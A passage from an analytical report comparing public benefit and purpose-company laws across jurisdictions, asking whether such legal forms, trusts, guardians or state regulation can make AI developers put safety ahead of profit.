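When the Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in 2013, it let shareholders who objected to their company becoming one demand appraisal, which requires the company to buy their shares at a value set by a court. Some shareholders might have invested in an ordinary company and not want their money used to balance profit against other interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on appraisal rights and special votes. At that time, a company needed the support of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or to stop being one.

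In 2020 Delaware repealed these special rules. A company can now become a PBC by an ordinary amendment to its certificate, which normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares. The repeal particularly helped listed companies, because they could not easily predict how many shareholders would demand a buyout. Veeva Systems, a software developer listed since 2013, converted in 2021.

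A PBC can give up the form by the same ordinary majority vote. Before 2020, holders of just over a third of the shares could block a company from dropping its public benefit. Now blocking it takes about half the shares, unless the certificate requires a larger majority to approve the change. The 2020 change probably led more companies to adopt the form, but it also made the commitment easier to undo.

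The amendments also gave directors more legal protection. Owning stock in the company no longer gives a director a conflict of interest by itself. By default, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith. A company still needs a clause in its certificate to excuse its directors from damages, but that clause now covers such failures unless the certificate provides otherwise. The amendments also extended the minimum holding in § 367 from derivative suits to all lawsuits over the balancing duty, so a shareholder with a few hundred dollars in stock can no longer try to avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

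### The Model Legislation and Nevada

Many other states based their laws on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template that B Lab promoted. Companies under the Model must pursue a "general public benefit", which means a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. They can add specific benefits, but these do not replace the general one. A company that chose to promote chess, for example, could not ignore its pollution. Joo objects that a purpose this broad could include almost anything, so nobody could prove that a company had violated it.

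The Model requires directors to "consider" the effects of their decisions, while Delaware requires them to "balance" interests. The D.C. Code's *Standard of conduct for directors* has a typical list of whom directors must consider, including shareholders, employees, suppliers' workers, customers and local communities. Most states, though not Delaware, already had "constituency statutes", which allow but do not require the directors of any corporation to consider such groups. Joo cites a 2022 study which found that companies in those states gave less attention to shareholders' concerns without giving more to anyone else's. The Model does require directors to consider these groups' interests, but not to act on them.

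Its reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. The company must report every year and assess its overall performance against an independent body's standard, though nobody has to audit the assessment.

The Model calls a benefit enforcement suit a "benefit enforcement proceeding". Under the text Prince reproduces in *B Lab Statutory Model*, only the company itself, holders of 2% of a class of its shares, or holders of 5% of its parent company can bring one. That text lacks Delaware's $2 million alternative for listed companies. In a $1.5 trillion company with a single class of shares, shareholders would need about $30 billion in stock to sue, so Delaware's rule is far more generous for giant listed companies.

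Nevada, where xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year, follows the Model with some changes. The table compares the three, using the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* for the last column.

| | Delaware | Model Legislation | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | At least one specific benefit | General benefit; specific ones optional | General benefit; specific ones optional |
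| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider listed interests | Consider listed interests; a company can give a specific benefit priority |
| Report | At least every two years, to shareholders, on the board's own standards | Every year, on a third-party standard, unaudited | Every year, on a third-party standard, unaudited; must be on the company's website if it has one |
| Who may sue | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if listed | The company; holders of 2% of a class or 5% of the parent | The same, plus any director and anyone the articles or bylaws authorise |
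| Money damages | Possible, but the certificate can excuse directors who had no conflict | None from the company | None from the company; a court may award legal costs |

Nevada requires a benefit corporation's annual report to include the board's opinion on whether the company materially failed to pursue its purpose and, if so, how. Few boards will volunteer that they failed, but a director who knows of a serious lapse would have reason to hesitate before approving a report that denies it. A company that does not deliver or post its report can be sued for that alone, whereas Joo notes that the Model specifies no penalty for a missing report.

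Giving up benefit corporation status is also harder in Nevada than in Delaware. Nevada requires approval by at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote.

The most interesting difference for safety is the priority clause. Nevada's directors do not have to put any interest first unless the company has stated in its articles that it intends to give priority to a specific benefit. Delaware's eight sections contain no such option. Under Nevada's law, an AI developer could name the prevention of serious accidents as a specific benefit and rank it above profit. The board in the delay example would then find it much harder to justify releasing the product for the sake of $500 million. Its members would still be presumed, as usual, to have acted properly, and would owe no damages for failing to pursue the benefit. But any director who voted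 against the release could take the matter to court, even without owning shares.

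## Purpose companies in the law of other countries

Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balancing duty, and British Columbia stayed close to the American approach. Some other countries give outsiders who own no shares some power to enforce the company's duties. Italy gives it to a consumer authority, France to any interested person and the United Kingdom to a special regulator. These powers range from removing a company's title as a purpose company to replacing its directors, but there is little sign that anyone uses them.

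### Italy's società benefit

Italy created the *società benefit* in paragraphs 376 to 384 of its budget law for 2016, as Sopranzi, Saggese and Russo note in *Le Società Benefit* (2024). Existing companies can adopt the status by amending their articles. The company must name one or more aims of "common benefit", which can be to create positive effects or reduce negative ones on people, communities, the environment, culture or other stakeholders. Its directors must balance these aims against the interests of shareholders and the people the business affects. The law's wording is close to Delaware's.

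Italy also requires the company to appoint someone, usually called the impact officer, to be responsible for the common benefit. *Le società benefit* (Fondazione Nazionale dei Commercialisti, 2017), a paper from the accountancy profession's research foundation, covers this role and the duties of management. The statute does not give the officer a veto, so the board could overrule an officer who asked for more testing of a product.

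Each year the company attaches a report to its accounts. The text of the law, which Felicità Pubblica reproduces, requires the report to describe the company's specific objectives, what the directors did to pursue them, and anything that prevented or slowed progress. The report must also assess the company's impact against an external standard. The company does this assessment itself, so Italy has no equivalent of the outside auditors who now judge B Corps.

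Directors who neglect the balancing duty are liable under the ordinary rules of the civil code. These rules mainly protect the company and its shareholders, but Article 2395 also lets a third party claim compensation for a loss that directors directly caused them. Canzian's thesis at the University of Padua has a section on claims by a purpose's intended beneficiaries and by people directly harmed. Beneficiaries would probably find such a claim difficult, because a person who merely failed to receive a promised benefit would struggle to prove a direct loss, especially if the company had promised to benefit everyone.

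The competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, supervises these companies. If a company does not pursue its stated aims, the authority can apply the rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices, which allow fines. The authority does not need to own shares or show that the company harmed it. However, parliament gave it no extra money for this work, and it is unclear how often, if ever, the authority has punished a company for neglecting its common benefit.

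These rules would apply most clearly to a developer that advertised its commitment to safety while abandoning its tests. They would be harder to enforce against one that ran the tests but released the model despite bad results, because it could argue that it had pursued its aim and balanced it against others, as the law required.

### France's société à mission

France created the *société à mission* in 2019 through the PACTE law, a broad business law. Like the Italian version, it is a status that existing companies adopt. More than 2,600 companies, including the food group Danone, have done so, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026). The company writes into its articles a *raison d'être*, or reason for being, and one or more social and environmental objectives.

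France does more than Italy or Delaware to check whether companies pursue their stated objectives. The company must set up a mission committee to monitor them. The committee's members must be separate from the company's governing bodies and include at least one employee (Yang Paya and Ziane, 2021). The committee reports every year, and it can carry out any check it thinks useful and demand any document it needs, according to the Observatoire des sociétés à mission's *Troisième baromètre*. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint a single mission officer instead.

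An accredited outside body then checks whether the company is meeting its objectives. The decree in the Journal officiel (2020) gives this verifier access to all the company documents it needs to form an opinion. It makes its first visit within 18 months and returns at least every two years, although small companies get more time. The company must publish the verifier's opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years.

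The weakness of the French system is that the company controls much of it. Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) points out that the company chooses its objectives, indicators, targets, committee members and verifier. Management appoints the verifier unless the articles provide otherwise, according to French Business Law, a website that translates French statutes. B Lab, by contrast, now assigns an auditor to each company. The researchers whose work Carenews describes defend the French arrangement as a "marriage between freedom and rigour" that lets each company define the impact it wants to have, but a company can also use that freedom to set easy targets.

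If a company breaks the conditions of the status, or the verifier concludes that it has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court. Under Article L210-11 of the French Commercial Code, the judge can order the company to remove the words "société à mission" from all its documents and websites, and can impose a fine to make it comply. This article gives the judge no power to make the company meet the objective, compensate anyone or withdraw a product.

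Suppose a French AI developer made it an objective to finish a fixed set of tests before every release, and then skipped them. Its committee could ask for the test records and its verifier would have to investigate, so the public might well learn of a lapse that a Delaware company could leave out of its report. But the verifier might not arrive until nearly two years after the release. An outsider who won in court would get the company's title removed, but the model would stay on the market.

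The system also depends on companies publishing their verifiers' opinions, and most have not. KPMG (2023) reviewed 50 sociétés à mission and found that nearly all had appointed a mission committee, including those small enough to do without one. But 56% of the reports it studied lacked the verifier's opinion. The French newsletter machineasens examined 537 companies that had changed their articles between late 2019 and May 2022, and found that only 24% had put the opinion on their websites (*Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*). Among companies founded with a mission in their articles, the figure was 13%.

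About 400 of the 537 companies had not published an opinion, the one document that outsiders are entitled to see, though some may have had an innocent reason, such as having closed or being late with a first audit. Of the available opinions, 78% were positive. Roughly 28 companies had a less favourable result, and at least some of them may have given an interested person grounds to go to court, but rulings under the article are hard to find. machineasens observes that nobody makes sure companies keep their commitments, and recommends appointing an authority to do so.

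According to Mediatico, the Communauté des entreprises à mission, the association that promotes the status, has asked for a period in which companies can correct a missed objective after a bad audit. This would be fair to a company that narrowly missed an ambitious target, and might encourage others to set one, but it would also make the court even less likely to use its power.

The association published a study in November 2026 with KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris-PSL. Of the companies that responded, 38% said they had given something up for the sake of their mission, with 24% naming a client and 15% a product or service. The figures are probably too high, because the companies were describing themselves to a body that campaigns for the status. But if even half of those companies reported accurately, some boards do turn down business because of a stated purpose, despite facing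 almost no threat of a lawsuit.

### The UK community interest company

The United Kingdom's community interest company (CIC) dates from 2005 and is the strictest of the four designs. Its founders must convince a regulator that a reasonable person could think its activities benefit the community. The company must file a public report every year on what it has done for that community and how it has involved the people it serves.

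The asset lock limits what owners can take out. A CIC cannot sell or give away its assets for less than they are worth, unless the recipient is another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or the transfer benefits the community. If it closes, it pays its debts and returns shareholders' original capital, and anything left goes to an asset-locked body. A CIC with shareholders can usually pay them no more than 35% of its distributable profits. Unlike a Delaware public benefit corporation, a CIC cannot turn back into an ordinary company.

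The dividend cap would change the incentives in the earlier example, where a delay costs shareholders $400 million, net of the saving in liability, and spares outsiders $1.9 billion of uncompensated harm. Under a 35% cap, shareholders could receive at most $140 million of the $400 million. A board that weighed only dividends against harm would then choose the delay if it valued a dollar of harm at more than about 7 cents, compared with 21 cents without the cap. The effect would be smaller if the directors also wanted the retained money for growth. The cap would also deter most of the investors an AI developer needs, which is probably the main reason no large developer resembles a CIC.

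The regulator has powers that no official has over a Delaware company's public benefit. It can investigate a CIC, appoint and remove directors, bring proceedings in the company's name and ask a court to wind it up. It can also order the transfer of a CIC's property to an official who holds it in trust (CIC Regulator, *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025*, 2025). By law, the regulator must use its supervisory powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs.

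In practice, the CIC regulator barely uses its powers. There were 37,081 CICs in March 2025, and the regulator received 36 complaints about them that year, fewer than one for every thousand companies. It opened no formal investigations. Earlier annual reports also recorded none, according to Preston's (2026) opinion piece for the charity news site Civil Society, *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*. In its 2022–23 report, the regulator called the absence of formal investigations "a fantastic achievement".

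Preston thinks the lack of complaints is more likely to mean that the public has not heard of the regulator than that CICs behave well. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate body, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025. In 2026 it found that two CICs had collected money without the right licences and put undue pressure on the public to donate, according to Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026). Courts have also fined a CIC, and the directors of another, for unlicensed collections. These cases involved breaches of general fundraising rules and did not test whether a company was serving its community.

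The office is also tiny. Preston describes it as one person with nine colleagues working part-time. That person is also the chief executive of Companies House, the national company registry. The office's income was about £474,000, roughly 1% of the budget of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The government wants to merge the office into Companies House. The register keeps growing. It had passed 42,000 companies by February 2026, according to a letter from the government spokesperson Anderson (2026) to a fellow peer.

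An office of this size could not judge whether an AI model was safe to release. A better-funded regulator with the same powers might be able to, since it could demand documents and remove directors who ignored a serious risk. It would also need technical staff and a standard to apply, which would make it more like a safety regulator than a supervisor of company purposes.

### Ordinary British companies

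Most British companies with a social aim, including most B Corps, are ordinary companies under the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", who in most companies are the shareholders. Directors must also "have regard to" matters such as the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. Lawyers call this "enlightened shareholder value". Directors have to consider these matters, but as part of working out what is good for shareholders.

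Section 172 also provides that if a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, directors must promote those purposes too. B Lab relies on this provision when it requires British companies seeking certification to add a social purpose to their articles alongside their members' benefit, a change that needs 75% of the votes. Under B Lab's standard wording, directors need not rank any stakeholder's interests above another's.

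Shareholders can enforce these duties through a derivative claim. Britain has no minimum shareholding like Delaware's, but a claimant needs the court's permission to continue the claim. In *ClientEarth v Shell* (2023), an environmental group with 27 shares in the oil company Shell tried to sue its directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused permission, largely because the law leaves directors to decide how to weigh climate risk against other considerations. Shell had no social purpose in its articles, but courts would probably defer to directors in a similar way if a purpose clause let them decide how to rank competing interests.

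The Better Business Act is a campaign, launched in 2021 with B Lab's British arm, to make this kind of purpose the default. Its proposed amendment to section 172 would require every company's directors to advance the interests of society and the environment alongside those of shareholders. Parliament has not adopted it. The change would apply to companies that would never adopt such a purpose voluntarily, including AI developers such as Google DeepMind's British company. It would still leave enforcement mainly to shareholders, and a subsidiary's only shareholder is usually its parent.

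### British Columbia's benefit company

British Columbia's law on benefit companies took effect on 30 June 2020 and is open to new and existing companies, according to the law firm Blakes. No official count of benefit companies there seems to be available. The province's *Business Corporations Act* (2002), which now contains the rules, requires a benefit company to name the public benefits it will promote and to commit to operating in a "responsible and sustainable manner". The Act defines this as taking into account the well-being of people the company affects, and trying to use no more than a fair share of environmental, social and economic resources. Delaware's law uses the same phrase but doesn't define it.

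Directors must balance these commitments with their ordinary duty to the company. Every year they have to assess the company's performance against a third party's standard and publish the results, along with anything that hindered that performance. To keep the third party independent, the law bars the company's directors, officers and shareholders from its governing body and requires it to disclose its funding and criteria. But the directors choose the standard and apply it themselves, and nobody has to audit the result.

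The law does not let people whose well-being the company affects, or people with an interest in its stated benefit, sue the directors over these duties. Only shareholders with a minimum holding, which closely follows Delaware's, can sue. A shareholder who wins cannot obtain damages.

The Globe and Mail reported that several Canadian law professors and corporate lawyers thought the law unnecessary and possibly harmful. Canadian directors could already consider employees, consumers and the environment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2008 case about the telecommunications company BCE. The critics feared that a special legal form would put new limits on who can hold companies to account. The bar on outsiders' lawsuits supports their concern, although the bar covers only the new duties.

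British Columbia makes it somewhat harder for a benefit company to drop its purpose. To give up that status, the company must pass a special resolution, which needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast, and shareholders who object can require the company to buy their shares at fair value. These purchases might be expensive if many shareholders are committed to the purpose.

### Latin America and Spain

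Several Latin American countries have passed laws on companies "of benefit and collective interest" (BIC, from the Spanish initials). Colombia was first in 2018, followed by Ecuador and Peru in 2020 and Uruguay in 2021. These laws generally combine a purpose in the articles, a duty to consider stakeholders and a regular public report. Colombia's companies supervisor can also remove the status for serious and repeated breaches, which makes the Colombian design closer to France's than to Delaware's. Spain recognised a similar type of company in a 2022 law on business creation and growth. Under that law, companies commit to a positive impact, greater transparency and consideration of stakeholders, but the law left the detailed criteria to later regulation.

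### Who can act besides shareholders

The table covers only powers to enforce a company's stated purpose, not ordinary claims such as negligence.

| Legal form | Does anyone other than a shareholder have the power to act? | What they can obtain | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: società benefit | Yes: the competition authority; possibly third parties with a direct loss | Fines and orders to stop misleading the public; compensation for a direct loss | Unclear |
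| France: société à mission | Yes: the public prosecutor and any interested person | Removal of the title | Rulings are hard to find, though most companies in machineasens' sample had not published the verifier's opinion |
| UK: community interest company | Yes: the CIC Regulator | New directors, protection of assets, a petition to wind up the company | No formal investigation in 2024–25 or, according to Preston, in earlier reports |
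| UK: ordinary company with B Lab's articles | No, apart from the company itself | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| British Columbia: benefit company | No; the statute bars affected people from suing over these duties | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Colombia: BIC company | Yes: the companies supervisor | Loss of the status | Unclear |

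## Three views of what a legal purpose can do

Outsiders and regulators in Britain, France and Italy rarely seem to use their powers to enforce a company's purpose, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can try. A legal purpose therefore has to take effect mainly through directors' decisions. Lawyers and scholars disagree about how well that can work. Supporters of the benefit corporation think it lets directors be careful if they already want to be. Sceptics think directors will keep choosing profit, because shareholders elect them and often pay them in stock. Others think the form can work only if someone with no stake in the profits has real power over the company.

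### Room to put safety first

B Lab campaigned for the benefit corporation because it saw ordinary company law as an obstacle to businesses with a social aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's structure, argue more cautiously in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation (PBC) lets a board pursue profit and a mission together. They add that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go together, since a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

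The most direct benefit of a legal purpose is protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, told TIME that shareholders would find it harder to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. He said it was very important to the company that nobody could force it to launch a model it was not sure was safe.

This protection matters most when someone offers a very high price for the company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who thinks Twitter's directors could not lawfully have refused Elon Musk's bid, told the Associated Press that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation. Delaware's balancing duty also applies to a sale, so the directors of a PBC can weigh the price against what the buyer would do with the company, such as closing its safety team.

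Supporters also expect the form to attract people who share the mission. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, argues that AI companies adopt it partly to reassure regulators and the researchers they hope to hire. Its example is Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's safety team before leaving for Anthropic in 2024. When he left, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His move is weak evidence that the legal form attracts people, because OpenAI was then controlled by a non-profit board with no duty to make money for shareholders, which was formally a stronger commitment than Anthropic's. Leike called for a change of culture at OpenAI, so he may have cared more about how Anthropic behaved than about its certificate of incorporation.

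Investors in a PBC know its purpose when they buy their shares, so they have less reason to complain when the board acts on it. The form clearly doesn't deter them, since Anthropic raised a record sum when it listed, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It is less clear whether those investors expect to pay for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

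A stated purpose also gives employees, journalists and officials something to quote when a company falls short. Variant points out that when a company warns about the dangers of its own technology, the government can hold it to its mission. Before Anthropic's listing, the Associated Press compared the company's pledge to humanity with the leeway in its filings. Such criticism can hurt a company that depends on its reputation, but only if outsiders learn what the company has done.

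The best objection is that directors hardly need the protection. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI and the law, notes that scholars consider the benefit corporation form nearly redundant. The business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary companies who consider other people's interests.

Supporters can reply that directors act on what they believe the law to be. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work the chapter builds on, observe that boards think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. A director who believes this may reject a costly delay that a court would have allowed. A statute that requires directors to weigh other interests could change that decision, even if it barely changes what courts allow. This seems plausible, but it is hard to test because the evidence would mostly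 consist of private boardroom conversations. The statute would also help only if directors already wanted to delay.

The founders believe that safety and profit go together. If they always did, an ordinary company would make the same decisions as a PBC, so the legal form matters only when the two conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Variant gives an example that does not meet that test. In 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, but a coordinated slowdown would also have held back its competitors while Anthropic was ahead.

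Morley and colleagues describe the benefit corporation form as Anthropic's first step and don't claim that it is enough. They call the trust that elects some of the company's directors the main innovation.

### Why profit may stay in charge

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) argues that directors cannot be relied on to look after everyone a company affects. As Fried and Reiter (2026) summarise the reasoning in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, investors appoint the directors of for-profit companies and often tie their pay to the share price, so directors have good reason to put shareholder value first when interests conflict.

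Becoming a PBC does not remove directors' incentives to favor profit. Shareholders normally still elect the board, and a director who owns stock still loses money by voting for a costly delay.

Hart and Zingales explain how a company can end up putting profit first even if most of its shareholders would prefer it to behave well, a process they call amoral drift. Suppose the company in the earlier delay example has a billion shares, and its board's decision to wait costs shareholders $400 million, or 40 cents a share. A bidder who plans to release the product at once offers 30 cents a share above the market price. Someone with 1,000 shares would make $300 by selling.

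If this shareholder's decision alone determined the outcome, selling would gain them $300 and cause strangers $1.9 billion of uncompensated harm, and most people would refuse. But with many other shareholders, the chance that these 1,000 shares decide the outcome might be one in ten million, which makes the expected harm from selling only $190. Even a shareholder who cared about a stranger's dollar as much as their own would take the $300. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. A board that wants to keep control can anticipate this, so it releases the product itself.

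The other cause of drift, according to Hart and Zingales, is the board's belief that it must maximise shareholder value. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form corrects that belief and gives directors legal grounds to resist a takeover bid, but shareholders can still replace them with directors who will accept it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that profit can override a company's legal purpose even when shareholders have no votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to increase profits, yet it took Altman back within five days. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

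The chapter calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders", groups that a company cannot do without and that have a large stake in its future profits. OpenAI's employees held equity that was quickly gaining value. A sale of their shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After Altman's firing, outside investors began to pull out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing the equity at zero. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

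The chapter describes its account of motives as speculation. In their letter to the board, the employees said that the firing had undermined OpenAI's mission and that the directors were not competent to oversee the company. Many of them may have meant it. Whatever their reasons, they were able to overrule a board that shareholders had no power over. According to the chapter, organising OpenAI as a PBC would probably not have prevented this. That seems right, because a PBC's board depends just as much on its staff and suppliers, and normally has to answer to shareholders as well.

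A stated purpose can restrain these pressures only if the company can fail at it. Vital Farms, an American egg producer, lists six public benefits in its charter. According to Variant, one is "bringing joy to our customers" and another is running a profitable business. A board with such a list could defend almost any decision by pointing to its profits.

The sceptics' argument is weaker when outside investors do not control the votes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters, while the trust can appoint a majority of the directors. A bidder could not take over the company by persuading thousands of small shareholders to sell. The Associated Press reports that the founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them care less about the share price. Employees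 do not always push for profit either. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) observes that technology workers have spoken up about harmful uses of their companies' products.

Sceptics can answer that founder control and the trust are additions to the PBC form, so they provide little evidence that the form itself works. Even with their pledge, the founders also have a reason to want a higher share price, because for every extra million dollars, a founder keeps $200,000 and has $800,000 more to give to causes they care about.

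*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also discusses ways to change these incentives. A company could give its executives and staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. In the delay example, an executive who owns 0.1% of the company would need a safety bonus of at least $400,000 to be no worse off for waiting. But safety is hard to measure. Research cited in the chapter found that companies set social and environmental targets that executives nearly always meet, and some dangers may not appear until long after the three years end. The chapter therefore favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust.

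A more radical idea is a bond that the company has to repay only if it misses a social goal. Suppose the company had borrowed $500 million that it would have to repay only if it released the product before finishing its safety tests. Releasing early would still earn it an extra $500 million, but it would have to repay the $500 million and could expect to pay another $100 million in liability, so even a board that cared only about profit would wait. The lenders would have spent $500 million to spare outsiders $2 billion in expected harm. A philanthropist might think that was worth the money, but an ordinary investor would not, and according to the chapter, there is probably not enough money of this kind to fund AI companies.

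### Guardians inside the company

Many people who accept the sceptics' account of these pressures think someone outside the market could resist them. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on AI and company law, says that the corporate form distributes authority over safety decisions, but the answers have to come from elsewhere. A company that meets its legal duties knows "where the fences stand", he writes, but nobody has told it "which way to walk". Some want a private body, such as a trust or foundation, to choose the direction, while others think only the government can.

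Variant recommends two private controls. The first gives the votes to a body with little or no financial stake in the company, and the second gives a mission body a specific veto that the board cannot remove. A right to be consulted is not enough, because the board can ignore the advice. Variant also suggests writing a purpose that a court could check, such as releasing advanced models only after a named safety evaluation.

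In the delay example, a clause like this would make the question whether the engineers had finished the evaluation, which is simpler than how to balance $500 million against harm to outsiders. This would be a large improvement on Delaware's default rules, but it would be rigid, since an evaluation chosen when the company was founded might miss the dangers of a model built five years later. Variant, a start-up investor, admits that both controls make it harder to raise money and suggests that founders introduce the stronger ones in stages.

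Its best evidence comes from companies that foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, and its charter forbids it to sell the shares that give it control. Research that Variant cites found that such companies are about as profitable as comparable investor-owned ones, take less risk and survive longer.

Fried and Reiter argue that Novo Nordisk is a poor guide to AI companies because its foundation's mission closely matches investors' interests. A safety body at an AI company may have to oppose investors over a single product worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They know of only three companies that have taken investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians with a sharply conflicting mission overrule the investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

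The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, harming both investors and their own cause. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever then owned, announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman, he returned to his job and most of them lost their board seats.

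Two failures are limited evidence, and neither board was trying to enforce a safety test. One dispute was about a political boycott, and the other was about whether directors could trust their chief executive. A narrow veto over product releases might cause fewer disputes, or at least disputes that the guardians could explain more easily to staff.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's version because a supermajority of investors can remove its guardians. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes Fried's prediction that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, "the guardians will back off". That power makes a disaster for investors less likely, but the paper concedes that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. In effect, investors decide how much profit the guardians may give up for safety. If investors would tolerate losing $100 million but not $400 million,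 guardians who wanted to keep their positions would let the company in the example release its product.

The other weakness of a private guardian is that it needs someone to make sure it does its job. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that only Anthropic and certain groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the terms of its trust. They might sue trustees who damaged the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks with other people's safety.

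A state attorney general can sometimes fill this gap. Variant describes how the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, tried to sell the company in 2002. No shareholder could have stopped the sale, but Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block it. Attorneys general have this power because they supervise charities. That role has also given them a say over OpenAI's non-profit, but an ordinary PBC has no such supervisor.

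Even a well-run guardian can restrain only its own company. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" competitors to take whatever profitable business guarded companies give up. In the delay example, customers would buy a rival's untested product while the careful company was still testing.

Fan and Nguyen propose a compulsory safety committee, which would partly solve this problem because the same rule would apply to every AI start-up and no founder would have to invent a structure. They compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and ask whether writing a public mission into a company's structure leads it to neglect ordinary good governance.

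Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, recommends something similar, but as advice to boards. He wants a committee of directors who know the industry to oversee legal compliance and harm to outsiders, because audit committees are already busy with the company's finances. He also warns that directors dislike admitting what they do not understand. He gives the example of Enron, the energy company, which claimed to have hedged against a fall in its own share price through entities funded almost entirely with its own shares. He argues that if the directors had asked someone to explain how this would work, they would have seen that it was not a hedge.

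Even if the law gave such a committee a veto, its members would owe their seats to shareholders in most companies. The committee would hold power outside the market only if someone other than shareholders chose its members.

### Leaving it to the state

Tallarita, who helped make the case against stakeholder governance, is also one of the clearest advocates of public regulation. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he draws five lessons and "one dire warning" from the turmoil at OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports the warning that once AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a board to shut it down. Even the most creative company structures, Tallarita writes, "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He compares AI to nuclear proliferation and biohazards,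 where the legal system does not rely on ordinary controls.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar conclusion after serving on the OpenAI board that fired Altman. In a passage quoted by TIME, they applaud private efforts to develop AI responsibly but say that self-regulation will prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". Their view carries some weight because they had held about as much formal power over an AI company as any private guardian could, and had used it.

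Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that he thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's. He still called such arrangements "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern AI that could match human abilities. His objection is partly about who should decide, because even wise and effective trustees would make choices for people who never elected them and cannot remove them.

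Strine points out that companies sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol for profit and never fully paid for the damage, while their shareholders often made back more than they had invested. He thinks society should expect the same with AI unless the law prevents it. He leans towards strict liability at first, so that a company would have to pay for harm caused by its AI even if the victim could not prove the company had been careless. If the company had too little money, liability would pass up the chain of ownership, if necessary to individual investors.

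In the delay example, the company expects to pay for only a twentieth of the $2 billion in harm. A board that cared only about profit would delay the product if it expected to pay for a quarter. Strict liability might well raise the share that far, because victims would no longer have to prove fault. If it did, the company would delay the product whatever its legal form and whoever sat on its board.

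However, liability makes a company pay after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe. This limit matters a great deal for AI. For risks of that size, Tallarita's comparison with nuclear weapons fits better, because the aim is to stop the dangerous act beforehand.

The main objection to relying on the state is that it may act too slowly or badly. Fried and Reiter note that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this fast, so they see some value in guardians inside the companies. Strine worries that technology companies will use their money to weaken the rules, or move to small countries that promise them protection from liability. He proposes limiting corporate political spending and having the large economies act together, but both are hard to achieve.

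In a more modest reply, Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", before governments take over. On this view, a PBC with a strong trust is worth having in the meantime, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to delay regulation.

### Where the views divide

The three camps disagree on four questions that evidence can help to answer. One is whether anyone enforces a stated purpose. Sceptics expect few successful cases, because directors can defend almost any balance they strike. Supporters can accept this, since they mainly want to protect careful directors from suits over lost profit. A ruling that upheld a costly safety decision at a PBC, where an ordinary company would have lost, would be good evidence for their view.

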